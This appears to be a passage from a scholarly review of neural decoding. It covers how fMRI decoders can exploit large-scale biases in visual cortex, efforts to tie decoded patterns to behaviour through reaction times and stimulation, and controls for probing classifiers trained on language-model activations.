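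The column explanation can also be tested by decoding which eye received the stimulus. Neurons that prefer the same eye form columns in V1 but not in V2 or V3, so a decoder that relied on columns should be most accurate in V1. In *Spatial scale and distribution of neurovascular signals*, accuracy in V2 and V3 was not significantly lower than in V1. Large-scale biases could explain why both eye and orientation can be decoded.

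The best recent evidence for a large-scale bias comes from Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*. They analysed responses to natural scenes recorded with a 7-tesla scanner, and used a model of V1 to allow for the effect of the window. A radial bias remained throughout V1. Roth and colleagues write that this settles a long-standing debate. It is strong evidence that fMRI can detect an orientation preference that the window doesn't create, but it leaves open how much the columns add. They also write that V1 probably contains several representations of orientation at different scales. Not all the data show the same coarse pattern. *Mapping spatial frequency preferences across human primary visual cortex* reports a preference for vertical gratings but no radial bias, although its model could not fit the centre and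 the edge of the visual field separately.

At ordinary voxel sizes, large-scale biases probably provide most of the signal, and nobody has shown that decoding needs the columns. Eye movements are unlikely to be the main source. When Kamitani and Tong showed a different grating on each side of the screen, activity in each half of the brain identified the grating on the opposite side 96% of the time but the one on the same side only 55% of the time. Eye movements would have affected both halves. They remain a risk in other designs. In *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing*, people's eye movements depended on the grating when the task made them attend to it, even though they were told to keep their eyes still.

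Applying the decoder's dictum to V1 would have led to the correct conclusion that it represents orientation, but it would have been wrong to assume that the decoder relied on the columns. Ritchie and colleagues go further and call the biases, in an important sense, artefacts of how the data reach the decoder. That description fits the effect of the window better than it fits the radial bias, which may be a real property of the neurons. Freeman and colleagues point out that some cells in the retina already have branches that stretch towards the centre of gaze, and that away from the centre, people detect radial lines better than other lines. The brain might use this bias, but the decoding results don't show that it does.

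### Motion in V1 and V5/MT+

V5/MT+ is a group of areas that respond strongly to motion. Most of its neurons respond best to a particular direction, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 do, and V1 has no columns for direction. Electrical stimulation of MT can change the direction a monkey reports seeing. If decoding accuracy measured how well an area represents a feature, direction should be easier to decode from V5/MT+ than from V1.

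Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, found the reverse. Volunteers watched red or green dots that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. Decoding accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, because the neurons in the two areas may be organised differently.

Seymour and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from another part of the experiment, which used two displays with the same colours and directions in different pairings. In one, red dots rotated clockwise over green dots that rotated anticlockwise, and in the other the colours were exchanged. A decoder could distinguish the displays from activity in V1, which they took to indicate "an explicit coding of conjunctions" there. This comparison is better controlled than the one between areas, because if voxels simply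 add up their responses to the two sets of dots, a bias for a colour or a direction will affect the response to both displays equally. But the result still doesn't show that a later stage reads the pairing from V1.

A difference in the number of useful voxels could explain the gap between the areas. If all voxels were equally informative and had independent noise, an area would need about eight times as many voxels to reach 86% as to reach 65%. A larger area can therefore give better decoding even if its neurons carry less information about direction.

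Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014), in *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*, found another cause. In V1, V2 and V3, responses were larger near the edge of the window from which the motion came, and decreased with distance from it. When dots drift to the right, for example, voxels that respond to the left side of the window are more active. A decoder can use this bias to distinguish directions even if each voxel contains equal numbers of neurons for every direction. V5/MT+ lacked this bias. According to *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion*, it instead favours motion towards the centre of gaze.

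Smaller voxels do not remove the problem. Beckett, Peirce and colleagues (2012, *Contribution of large scale biases in decoding of direction-of-motion*) examined large-scale biases in high-resolution scans. Schellekens, Van Wezel and colleagues (2013, *Integration of Motion Responses Underlying Directional Motion Anisotropy*) investigated whether these biases arise because V1 combines the signals of motion detectors along a moving object's path.

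The bias explains why straight motion is easy to decode from V1, but it may not explain the 86% for rotating dots, because dots that rotate around the centre of a round window move along its edge and never away from it. A decoder of motion may also rely partly on the orientation of the blurred streaks that moving objects leave. Chetverikov and Jehee (2023), in *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, found evidence that the visual system uses this orientation to estimate direction. But a streak shows only the line along which something moved, so clockwise and anticlockwise rotation leave the same streaks, and streaks may not explain the 86% either.

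The cause of that difference therefore remains uncertain. V1 carries information about motion in depth too. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) could use activity in V1 and in all three motion areas they tested to decode whether something was moving towards or away from the viewer.

Researchers can sometimes design an experiment so that a known bias can't explain the result. The study of the double-drift illusion, in which a moving patch seems to follow a different path from its real one, decoded the illusory path from V5/MT+. Its two conditions had equal leftward and rightward motion, so an overall preference for motion towards the centre of gaze was unlikely to explain the result. The decoder could still have been using a map of position within the area.

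Results for colour show how much such comparisons depend on the method. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* used optical imaging, which records activity from the surface of the brain, and decoded eight hues least accurately from V1. An earlier fMRI study of people had decoded hue best from V1, but it used different numbers of voxels in different areas. When another study used equal numbers, decoding was more accurate from V2 than from V1. In the macaques, the patches of cortex that prefer a particular hue are smallest in V1, so poor decoding there may partly reflect how the neurons are arranged.

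### Face identity in macaques

The macaque brain has several patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Tsao and colleagues reported in 2006 that 97% of the cells that responded to images in one pair of these patches responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in macaque face patches. With fMRI, they could decode the angle from which a face was seen in every patch, which agreed with the recordings. They could not decode whose face it was, although neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain carried that information very strongly. The difference was clearest in a patch called AL, where the neurons encode both viewpoint and identity. Since fMRI could decode viewpoint there,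 poor scans or an unsuitable patch of cortex are unlikely to explain the failure to decode identity.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to be near one another, so their preference still shows in a voxel's average activity. Neurons that prefer the same identity are more scattered, so their preferences largely cancel out.

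A simple calculation shows how much clustering matters. Suppose that a voxel contains 630,000 neurons and that each responds one unit more strongly either to face A or to face B. If the neurons form equal clusters that share a preference, and each cluster's preference is random, the typical difference in the voxel's average activity is the square root of the cluster size divided by the number of neurons:

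| Neurons in each cluster | Typical difference in the voxel's average response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 units |
| 100 | 0.013 units |
| 10,000 | 0.13 units |

Each neuron distinguishes the faces equally well in all three cases, but the voxel's signal is 100 times stronger in the third case than in the first. The decoder's chance of success depends on how strong this signal is relative to the scanner's noise.

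Dubois had the same difficulty outside the face patches. In his thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), he looked for activity that was specific to a familiar person, such as Brad Pitt, and did not depend on whether volunteers saw the person, heard them or read their name. He found no significant evidence of such activity, even in regions where recordings from patients had found single neurons that responded this way. His attempt to reproduce another single-neuron result, that neurons in the right amygdala respond more strongly to animals, was also mostly disappointing.

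Other fMRI studies have decoded identity more successfully. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, distinguished between two famous faces using activity in a face-selective region of the human brain. This study and the macaque study differed in species, faces and how familiar the subjects were with the faces, so their results do not conflict. The human study did not record directly from the neurons in that region, so it can't show whether the decoder used their code for identity or some other difference between the two faces.

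The macaque result weakens conclusions from failed decoding elsewhere. For example, Kamitani and Tong could not decode the orientation of gratings from V5/MT+, and considered this consistent with the area being more sensitive to motion than to form. But neurons there could prefer particular orientations without being clustered enough for fMRI to detect those preferences.

### Recording from individual neurons

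Much of this uncertainty comes from averaging within voxels. If researchers record the same neurons separately, a decoder can weight one positively and its neighbour negatively, so it doesn't depend on clustering or on how a voxel happens to sample the columns. Graf and colleagues (2011), in *Decoding the activity of neuronal populations in macaque primary visual cortex*, estimated orientation from a linear combination of the responses of simultaneously recorded neurons.

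In recordings from mouse V1 described in *Independent Encoding of Orientation and Mean Luminance by Mouse Visual Cortex*, the neurons most informative about orientation were intermingled with those most informative about brightness. On average, 34% of the neurons in the top 10% for one feature were also in the top 10% for the other. Yet the two features varied along directions in activity space that were almost at right angles, so a decoder could read either feature with little interference from the other. A voxel that averaged activity over the whole patch would lose most of this structure.

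Edges remain a problem when researchers record from neurons, because neurons respond to edges too. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* examined 363 neurons from six mice in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct attention. When a grating had an edge, neurons that responded to that part of the visual field became more active and more selective for orientation. A decoder trained on these neurons might appear to read the grating's orientation even though part of its information came from the edge. Even with the right stimuli, a linear decoder can still use any information that helps it classify them.

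Failure to decode a feature is more informative with dense recordings than with fMRI, provided the recordings include enough of the relevant neurons. If only one neuron in 1,000 carried information about a face's identity, a random sample of 100 neurons would have about a 10% chance of including one that did. Decoding would then usually fail, even with perfect measurements of the recorded neurons.

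## Linking decoded patterns to behaviour and to interventions on the brain

Even a recording of every neuron in a region would not show whether the rest of the brain uses the information there. Researchers can check this by comparing a decoder's performance with people's behaviour, which depends on how their own brains use the activity. They can test whether the decoder does well when the person does, and whether it makes more errors on pictures the person finds difficult. They can also change the activity directly and see whether behaviour changes.

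### Comparing the decoder's performance with the person's

*Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out* (Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, 2007) reports one of the first such tests, which compared brain activity on trials that people got right and trials they got wrong. Volunteers in the scanner judged the shapes of objects. The category of shape could be decoded from both retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas laid out as maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area that responds to objects. In LOC, the category was decodable only on correct trials, whereas the pattern in retinotopic cortex was no stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones.

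Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out some of these patterns during the task but not others. The result for LOC fits this conclusion, because people who rely on a pattern should make more mistakes when it is weak. But a lapse of attention could also weaken the pattern in LOC and separately cause a wrong answer.

The result for retinotopic cortex is harder to interpret. A person's retina may respond equally well on correct and incorrect trials, yet the person could not do the task without it. Early visual areas may also supply information that the task requires, while the mistakes arise at a later stage. Comparing correct and incorrect trials is therefore more useful for finding where differences in performance arise than for identifying which information the brain uses.

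A more detailed comparison uses several levels of difficulty. Philiastides and Sajda (2006) recorded electrical activity from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) while people made a visual decision. They plotted accuracy against the quality of the evidence, both for the people (a psychometric function) and for a decoder (a "neurometric" function). At certain moments after the picture appeared, the two curves did not differ significantly.

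Matching curves are limited evidence because a person and a decoder can be equally accurate without making the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of trials at some level of difficulty, and each trial has two possible answers. If they make their mistakes on the same trials, they always agree. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the curves look the same. A decoder's accuracy also depends on how many sensors it has and how noisy they are, so whether it matches a person's accuracy depends partly on the equipment.

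### The critics' proposal

Ritchie and colleagues don't think such links to behaviour are enough, partly because the information may be in a format that the brain has to transform before it can be read out. They propose using a psychological model of how people make the judgement to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. Behaviour then provides the evidence about read-out that a linear decoder can't.

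Psychologists have used suitable models for decades. They ask people how similar various things are and arrange the things as points in a "psychological space", with similar things close together. They use the positions to predict what people will do. In a prototype model, people classify an animal as a bird if it is near the average bird. In an exemplar model, they compare it with all the individual birds they remember. In a decision-boundary model, boundaries divide the space into regions, and the answer depends on which region the animal falls in. If the activity of a brain area implements such a space, the same models should predict behaviour from that activity.

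The simplest way to link activity patterns to behaviour is to compare the similarities among the patterns directly with the similarities people report. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of Sha and colleagues (2015), who collected similarity ratings for many pictures of animals and objects, then looked for brain regions where the activity patterns had a similar arrangement. A single dimension best accounted for the patterns in those regions. It seemed to be a continuum from less to more animate, not a division into two categories.

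A decoder trained on two categories could easily have missed this. Suppose that a region's response is 5 for a monkey, 3 for a bird, 1 for a beetle and −1 for a hammer. A decoder with a threshold of 0 would correctly label all four as animals or objects, but it would do just as well if the response were 3 for every animal and −3 for every object. The beetle's response is closer to the hammer's than to the monkey's only in the first case. People's similarity ratings can show which set of responses better matches their judgements.

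### Distance from the decision boundary

Another version of the proposal predicts how long people take to answer. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, set out the reasoning, which comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this theory, an observer telling two kinds of stimulus apart gets an amount of evidence that varies from trial to trial, so the two kinds produce overlapping bell curves. The observer sets a boundary between the curves and gives one answer when the evidence is above it and the other when it is below.

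Evidence close to the boundary is ambiguous. Suppose the evidence averages +1 for living things and −1 for non-living things, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the boundary is at 0. If the two are equally common, evidence of x gives odds of e²ˣ to 1 that a thing is living. The odds are about 1.5 to 1 at x = 0.2 and about 20 to 1 at x = 1.5. People generally decide more slowly when the evidence is ambiguous, so they should be slower for stimuli near the boundary.

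Linear discriminant analysis, a common linear decoder, has the same structure. It finds the direction in activity space that best separates the two categories relative to the spread within each, reduces each pattern to a position along that direction, and sets a boundary between the categories. If people base their decisions on the same activity, a picture's distance from the decoder's boundary should predict how quickly they classify it.

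To test this, researchers first train the decoder to tell the categories apart. They then calculate how far the activity for each picture lies from the boundary. Next, they measure how long people take to classify each picture, either in the scanner or in a separate experiment. Finally, they correlate the distances with the reaction times. The prediction is a negative correlation, because greater distances should go with shorter times. Here are some invented results for five pictures of animals:

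| Picture | Distance from boundary (rank) | Reaction time (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.0 (5) | 450 ms (2) |
| Horse | 2.2 (4) | 430 ms (1) |
| Bird | 1.6 (3) | 470 ms (3) |
| Fish | 0.9 (2) | 510 ms (5) |
| Beetle | 0.3 (1) | 490 ms (4) |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 36, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 36/120 = −0.8. All five pictures are on the correct side of the boundary, so the decoder's accuracy would be 100% whatever the order of the distances. The test therefore uses information that accuracy leaves out.

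Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014), in *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, applied the method to fMRI scans of the human inferior temporal cortex from an earlier experiment with 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. A different group of people classified the same pictures as animate or inanimate. They answered faster for pictures farther from the boundary, even though the people in the scanner had not been classifying anything.

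Carlson and colleagues also converted each distance into a rate of evidence accumulation, using a model in which a decision occurs when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10 units, a picture that supplies 0.5 units per step takes 20 steps and one that supplies 0.2 takes 50. The simulated decision times correlated with the real ones. This shows how distance could affect decision time, but it is not separate evidence for a link between them, because the simulated times were calculated from the same distances.

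A second experiment used MEG to find out when the link appears. In *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) showed people 24 pictures, each with a letter on top. In some blocks people judged whether the object was animate, which took 469 milliseconds on average. In others they judged whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. Animacy could be decoded from 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and best between 120 and 240 milliseconds.

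Distances from the animacy boundary predicted how quickly people classified the objects but not how quickly they classified the letters, as one would expect if the link were specific to the animacy judgement. Distances recorded during the letter task also predicted reaction times in the animacy task. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from preparing or making a response about animacy, since people doing the letter task had no such response to make.

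The timing fitted the hypothesis less well. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson had expected the link during the period of best decoding. It was already present when decoding first rose above chance, and it disappeared between 160 and 180 milliseconds, in the middle of the period of best decoding. Over the whole recording, better decoding went with a stronger link. But they averaged the data across people before calculating this correlation, which makes weak effects easier to find and makes it less certain that the relationship would hold in other people.

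### Decodable information with no link to behaviour

If decodable information were always in a form that people use, the reaction-time test would succeed wherever decoding did. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, compared the two across the brain using a "searchlight", which repeats the analysis on a small cluster of voxels around each point. At each point, they recorded whether a decoder could tell two categories apart and whether distance from the decoder's boundary predicted reaction times.

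They used scans from two experiments with 15 people each, one with 92 pictures and the other with 118. For each judgement, another 50 people classified the pictures online. These are the numbers of voxels that passed each test:

| Judgement | Category decodable | Distance predicts speed for the first category | Distance predicts speed for the second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first experiment) | 11,745 | 6,410 | 0 |
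| Animate or inanimate (second experiment) | 8,824 | 2,015 | 0 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 | 0 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 | 154 |

Faces and bodies were decodable in almost as many places as animacy was in the same experiment, but few of those places had any link to behaviour. The difference between humans and animals was decodable from nearly 5,000 voxels, with no detectable link to behaviour. In the second experiment, which covered the whole brain, animacy was decodable from the prefrontal cortex, but there was no evidence of a link there either. For animacy, the share of voxels linked to behaviour increased from early to late areas along the ventral stream, a pathway important for recognising objects, and decreased along the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain.

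These counts don't show that the brain ignores the remaining information. The second experiment's test for animate pictures used only 27 pictures, so it could easily have missed weak links. The brain may also combine activity over a larger area than the searchlight did, or use the information for another task. Ritchie and Carlson add that the model may be wrong. If people classify things by comparing them with remembered examples, the distance to a flat boundary may be the wrong thing to measure, even in a region that they use for classifying.

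The model has repeatedly failed to predict how quickly people recognise something as inanimate, although distances did predict how quickly they recognised something as animate. One explanation is that people look for signs of life and answer "inanimate" if they find none in time. Grootswagers and colleagues tested this with faces and bodies, since neither category is defined as the absence of the other, and found that distances predicted response speed only for faces. They suggest that people may still have treated the task as "face or not". But in the food task, distances predicted response speed only for things that were not food, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

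The reaction times support a link between decoded patterns and behaviour for only one side of the division between living and non-living things. This also complicates the interpretation of decoding, because researchers often assume that the brain makes the same two-way division as the decoder.

### Could unused information pass?

A harder problem for the critics' proposal is that information the brain doesn't use might still predict reaction times. This might happen if some other property of the pictures affects both brain activity and reaction times. For example, larger or more colourful objects may be easier to recognise and also produce more distinctive activity. Grootswagers and colleagues point out that this may be part of how people do the task, but it can also mislead researchers about which property the activity represents.

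Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, addressed this by separating animacy from shape. They used eight pictures each of pets, insects, tools and vegetables. The insects and tools were elongated, and the pets and vegetables were rounded, so shape did not predict animacy. As a check, they trained a decoder on a simple description of the lines and textures in one pair of groups and tested it on the other pair. It identified shape 88% of the time but animacy only 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

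In LOC, the correlation between distance and reaction time (adjusted for errors) was −0.58 on average for animate pictures. Since shape no longer coincided with animacy, this study gives better evidence than the earlier ones that people use information about animacy itself. The correlation for inanimate pictures was only −0.12, although the data were reliable enough to reveal a stronger one.

In the early visual cortex, animacy was not decodable, but distances from the animacy boundary still predicted reaction times for animate pictures, with a correlation of −0.13. Ritchie and Op de Beeck suggest that simple visual properties affect how easily people classify a picture, even when those properties don't indicate whether it shows something alive. A blurred outline, for instance, might slow people down. A correlation with reaction time therefore doesn't guarantee that a region has the information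 the decoder was trained to find.

This correlation was small, and a researcher could exclude such cases by also requiring successful decoding. But this would not exclude a region that only copies another region's signals. Suppose that people base their answers on region A, and that A also sends its signals to region B, which has no effect on the answers. The patterns in B will have much the same structure as those in A. If the distances in A have a correlation of −0.58 with reaction time, and the distances in B equal those in A plus an equal amount of unrelated variation, the correlation in B will be −0.58/√2, or about −0.41. B would then pass both the decoding test and the reaction-time test. If the scanner measured B more cleanly than A, B might even appear more likely than A to be the region people base their answers on.

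Ritchie and colleagues argue that in studies like these it is implausible that the information is present but badly formatted, because its format predicts behaviour. That is a good reply to the worry about format, but the copy in B is well formatted and still goes unused. Grootswagers and colleagues describe a realistic case of the same kind. They found that distance in V4, an intermediate visual area, was linked to reaction time. The brain might use V4 directly for quick decisions, or V4 might only pass its structure on to later areas that determine the answer. Their measurements fit both accounts. They claim only that the information is in a suitable form for the brain to use, and call for experiments that interfere with the regions they identified.

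The proposal also depends on researchers having the right model. Ritchie and Op de Beeck asked people to sort the same pictures into things found indoors (the pets and tools) and things found outdoors (the insects and vegetables), a task that neither animacy nor shape alone could solve. The researchers added each picture's distances from the animacy and shape boundaries and tested whether the total predicted reaction times. It did so only weakly, with a correlation of −0.12 in LOC for the indoor pictures and no reliable link for the outdoor ones. People sorted the pictures with 81% accuracy, so their brains must have used some relevant information. The weak result may only mean that adding the distances is a poor model of how they did it.

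Predicting reaction times is still better evidence of representation than decoding alone. A decoder can succeed by using a trace that the brain ignores, but there is usually no reason for the size of that trace to vary with how hard each picture is for a different group of people. The exceptions are traces that share a cause with the information people use, most clearly copies of that information. In Baker and colleagues' terms, a behavioural link is strong evidence that information is usable but weaker evidence that the brain uses it.

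### Stimulating neurons

Electrical stimulation can distinguish region A from region B in the example above, because changing the activity in A should change people's answers and changing the activity in B should not.

The classic experiment was on MT, the motion area in which neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction. Salzman and colleagues (1990) trained monkeys to report which way a display of dots was moving. They found clusters of neurons with a shared preference and passed a small current through them while the monkeys watched the dots. Stimulation made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. Mere distraction would have made them less accurate without favouring that direction.

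Afraz and colleagues (2006) stimulated small groups of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex while the monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites made the monkeys answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. Stimulating other sites did not have this effect. The selectivity measured in recordings therefore correctly predicted how stimulation would affect the monkeys' judgements.

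Parvizi and colleagues (2012) studied a patient with epilepsy who already had electrodes on his brain for medical reasons. When they stimulated two face-selective sites in his fusiform gyrus, which contains the fusiform face area, he said that the face of the person in front of him changed. Other objects changed much less. Because he could describe what he saw, this experiment gives more direct evidence than the monkey studies that stimulation affected perception and not only the choice of answer.

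These experiments show that activity in the stimulated areas can affect behaviour or experience, which no decoding score could show, but they don't settle what the activity represents. The monkeys in the motion experiment might have chosen "right" because the neurons represent rightward motion, or because their activity biases later areas towards the answer on the right. The sites in the face experiment could represent faces, or a combination of features that faces usually have. Stimulation therefore doesn't remove the problem of coinciding categories.

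Stimulation also reveals little about the format of the information. A current activates many neurons around the electrode, in a pattern that probably never occurs naturally. Stimulation had a specific effect in MT because neighbouring neurons there have similar preferences. The two neurons in the earlier examples respond with 3 and 1 to a left-leaning grating and with 1 and 3 to a right-leaning one. Suppose a later neuron subtracts the second response from the first, and the animal's answer depends on the result. If an electrode adds 2 to both responses, the left-leaning grating produces 5 and 3. The difference is still 2, so the animal's answer will not change, even though it depends entirely on these neurons.

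A failed stimulation experiment is poor evidence that the brain doesn't use a particular code. The difficulty is greatest where neurons with different preferences are mixed together, as they are for face identity in some macaque face patches. fMRI decoding also tends to fail in these places, so the two methods can miss the same information for the same reason.

Even when stimulating a region changes behaviour, the effect may come through another region, because activity spreads along the brain's connections. If region B in the earlier example had connections back to region A, stimulating B could alter the person's answers even though B normally plays no part in producing them. Researchers can check for this by recording from other regions during stimulation, or by silencing B to see whether people still perform normally.

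### Changing the decoded pattern itself

A closer test of the decoder's dictum would change the pattern that the decoder uses, not just the overall activity of a region. Decoded neurofeedback does this indirectly. Shibata and colleagues (2011) first trained a decoder to identify the orientation of gratings from fMRI activity in early visual cortex. They then asked participants to try to make a disc grow, with no grating on the screen. Participants weren't told that the disc's size depended on how closely their brain activity matched the decoder's pattern for one orientation. After several days of training, participants were better at identifying gratings of that orientation.

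The result links the decoded pattern to perception more specifically than stimulation of a whole region could. But many different patterns give a linear decoder the same score. If the decoder gives two voxels weights of +1 and −1, activity of 3 and 1 produces a score of 2, and so does activity of 5 and 3 or of 2 and 0. So people could have earned a large disc with patterns that differed considerably from the one a real grating produces. fMRI decoders of orientation probably rely mostly on large-scale biases in V1, so the training may also have worked by changing a coarse pattern that accompanies the neurons' finer code for orientation.

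Researchers can control the pattern more precisely in mice, by making neurons sensitive to light and aiming light at chosen cells. Marshel and colleagues (2019) used this method in mice that had learned to respond differently to two orientations. When they activated neurons in the visual cortex that preferred one of the orientations, the mice tended to give the correct response for that orientation. Unlike an electrode, this method can activate one cell without activating its neighbour, so researchers could also use it to test codes in which cells with different preferences are mixed together.

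Even here the researchers did not fully control the pattern. Once they activated enough of the chosen neurons, many others with similar preferences became active too. The behaviour could have depended on the chosen neurons, the others, or both. To find out which, the researchers would have to activate the first group while keeping the second silent. In an artificial network, by contrast, a researcher can set the activation of each unit exactly.

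## Probing classifiers on neural network activations

The objections to brain decoding that come from coarse measurement do not apply to artificial networks. A probe reads the exact activations that the next layer takes as input, so it can't succeed because of head movements or fail because a scanner averaged over neurons with opposite preferences.

The assumption that a linear decoder resembles the system's own read-out is also more plausible in a network. A unit in the next layer typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a nonlinear function to it, so it could read whatever a linear probe can if it had the right weights and received input from the whole layer. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), which compares probing with brain decoding, points out that the match is not exact. Most transformations between the layers of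 language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the network can use.

The objection that decoders are greedy also applies to probes. A probe can be perfectly accurate by using a difference in activations that has no effect on any later unit, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on those units' weights.

### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose a probe uses a network's activations for each word in a sentence to identify the word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. The network may have computed each word's grammatical role from its context. Or the activations may only encode which word it is, which is often enough to determine the part of speech, since "the", for example, is never a verb. In that case, the probe may have learned from its training labels which words are nouns, verbs and so on.

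Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Ivanova and colleagues compare the problem to what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". In a language model, the input text is the equivalent of the retina, and a powerful enough probe could work out the parts of speech from it by itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, and rejects Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers. Researchers have developed several controls to separate a probe's contribution to its results from that of the activations it is trained on.

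### Untrained networks

One control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the probe's success must come from the input or from the probe.

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a partly untrained network. ELMo turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and then combines it with the surrounding words in two further layers. The comparison network used the same trained word vectors but had not been trained to combine them. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from the comparison network, 97.2% from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. Training made a larger difference when the probe had to find which other word each word depended on grammatically. Accuracy was 79.9% for the comparison network, 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 84.5% for its second.

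Random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded the value of one of an untrained network's 32 inputs with at least 98% accuracy from the last layer before the output (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*).

Later studies of larger models found that this baseline still matters. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on a randomly initialised one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that researchers hope to interpret. It found that automated interpretability scores for these features were similar for trained and randomised models.

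The untrained-network baseline shows how high a probe can score when the network has learned nothing. But equal scores don't show that a trained and an untrained network carry the same information. A trained layer might discard a word's identity and keep its grammatical role, while an untrained layer does the opposite, and a probe could score well on either.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task tests how much the probe could have learned by itself. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, such as 12 for "run" and 31 for "the", and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to predict them is to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

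selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for ELMo's first layer show why this matters:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at identifying parts of speech, but over 20 points better at memorising random tags. Its mistakes also suggest that it combined clues in ways the linear probe could not. For example, it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, possibly because it used both the final "s" and the signs of a name. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It did not reliably improve selectivity.

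Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe's accuracy there depended more on grammatical information that the network had computed.

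High selectivity can be evidence that a probe didn't merely memorise its labels, but it can't show that the network computed the property or uses it. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 even on the untrained network. Words with the same part of speech may have similar vectors, which would make real tags easier to learn than random ones without any use of context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

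Other researchers criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve a control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. It reached 74% accuracy on random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method itself contributed less to performance than ordinary probes did. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations identify the word, so control accuracy depends on the activations too.

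Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states from the same position.

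They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so position could not explain all of their success.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one finds a simple rule and the other has to memorise thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference in bits. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations, and they count how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

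If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label costs 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. The receiver also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is:

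code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label, from the probe trained on the earlier blocks)

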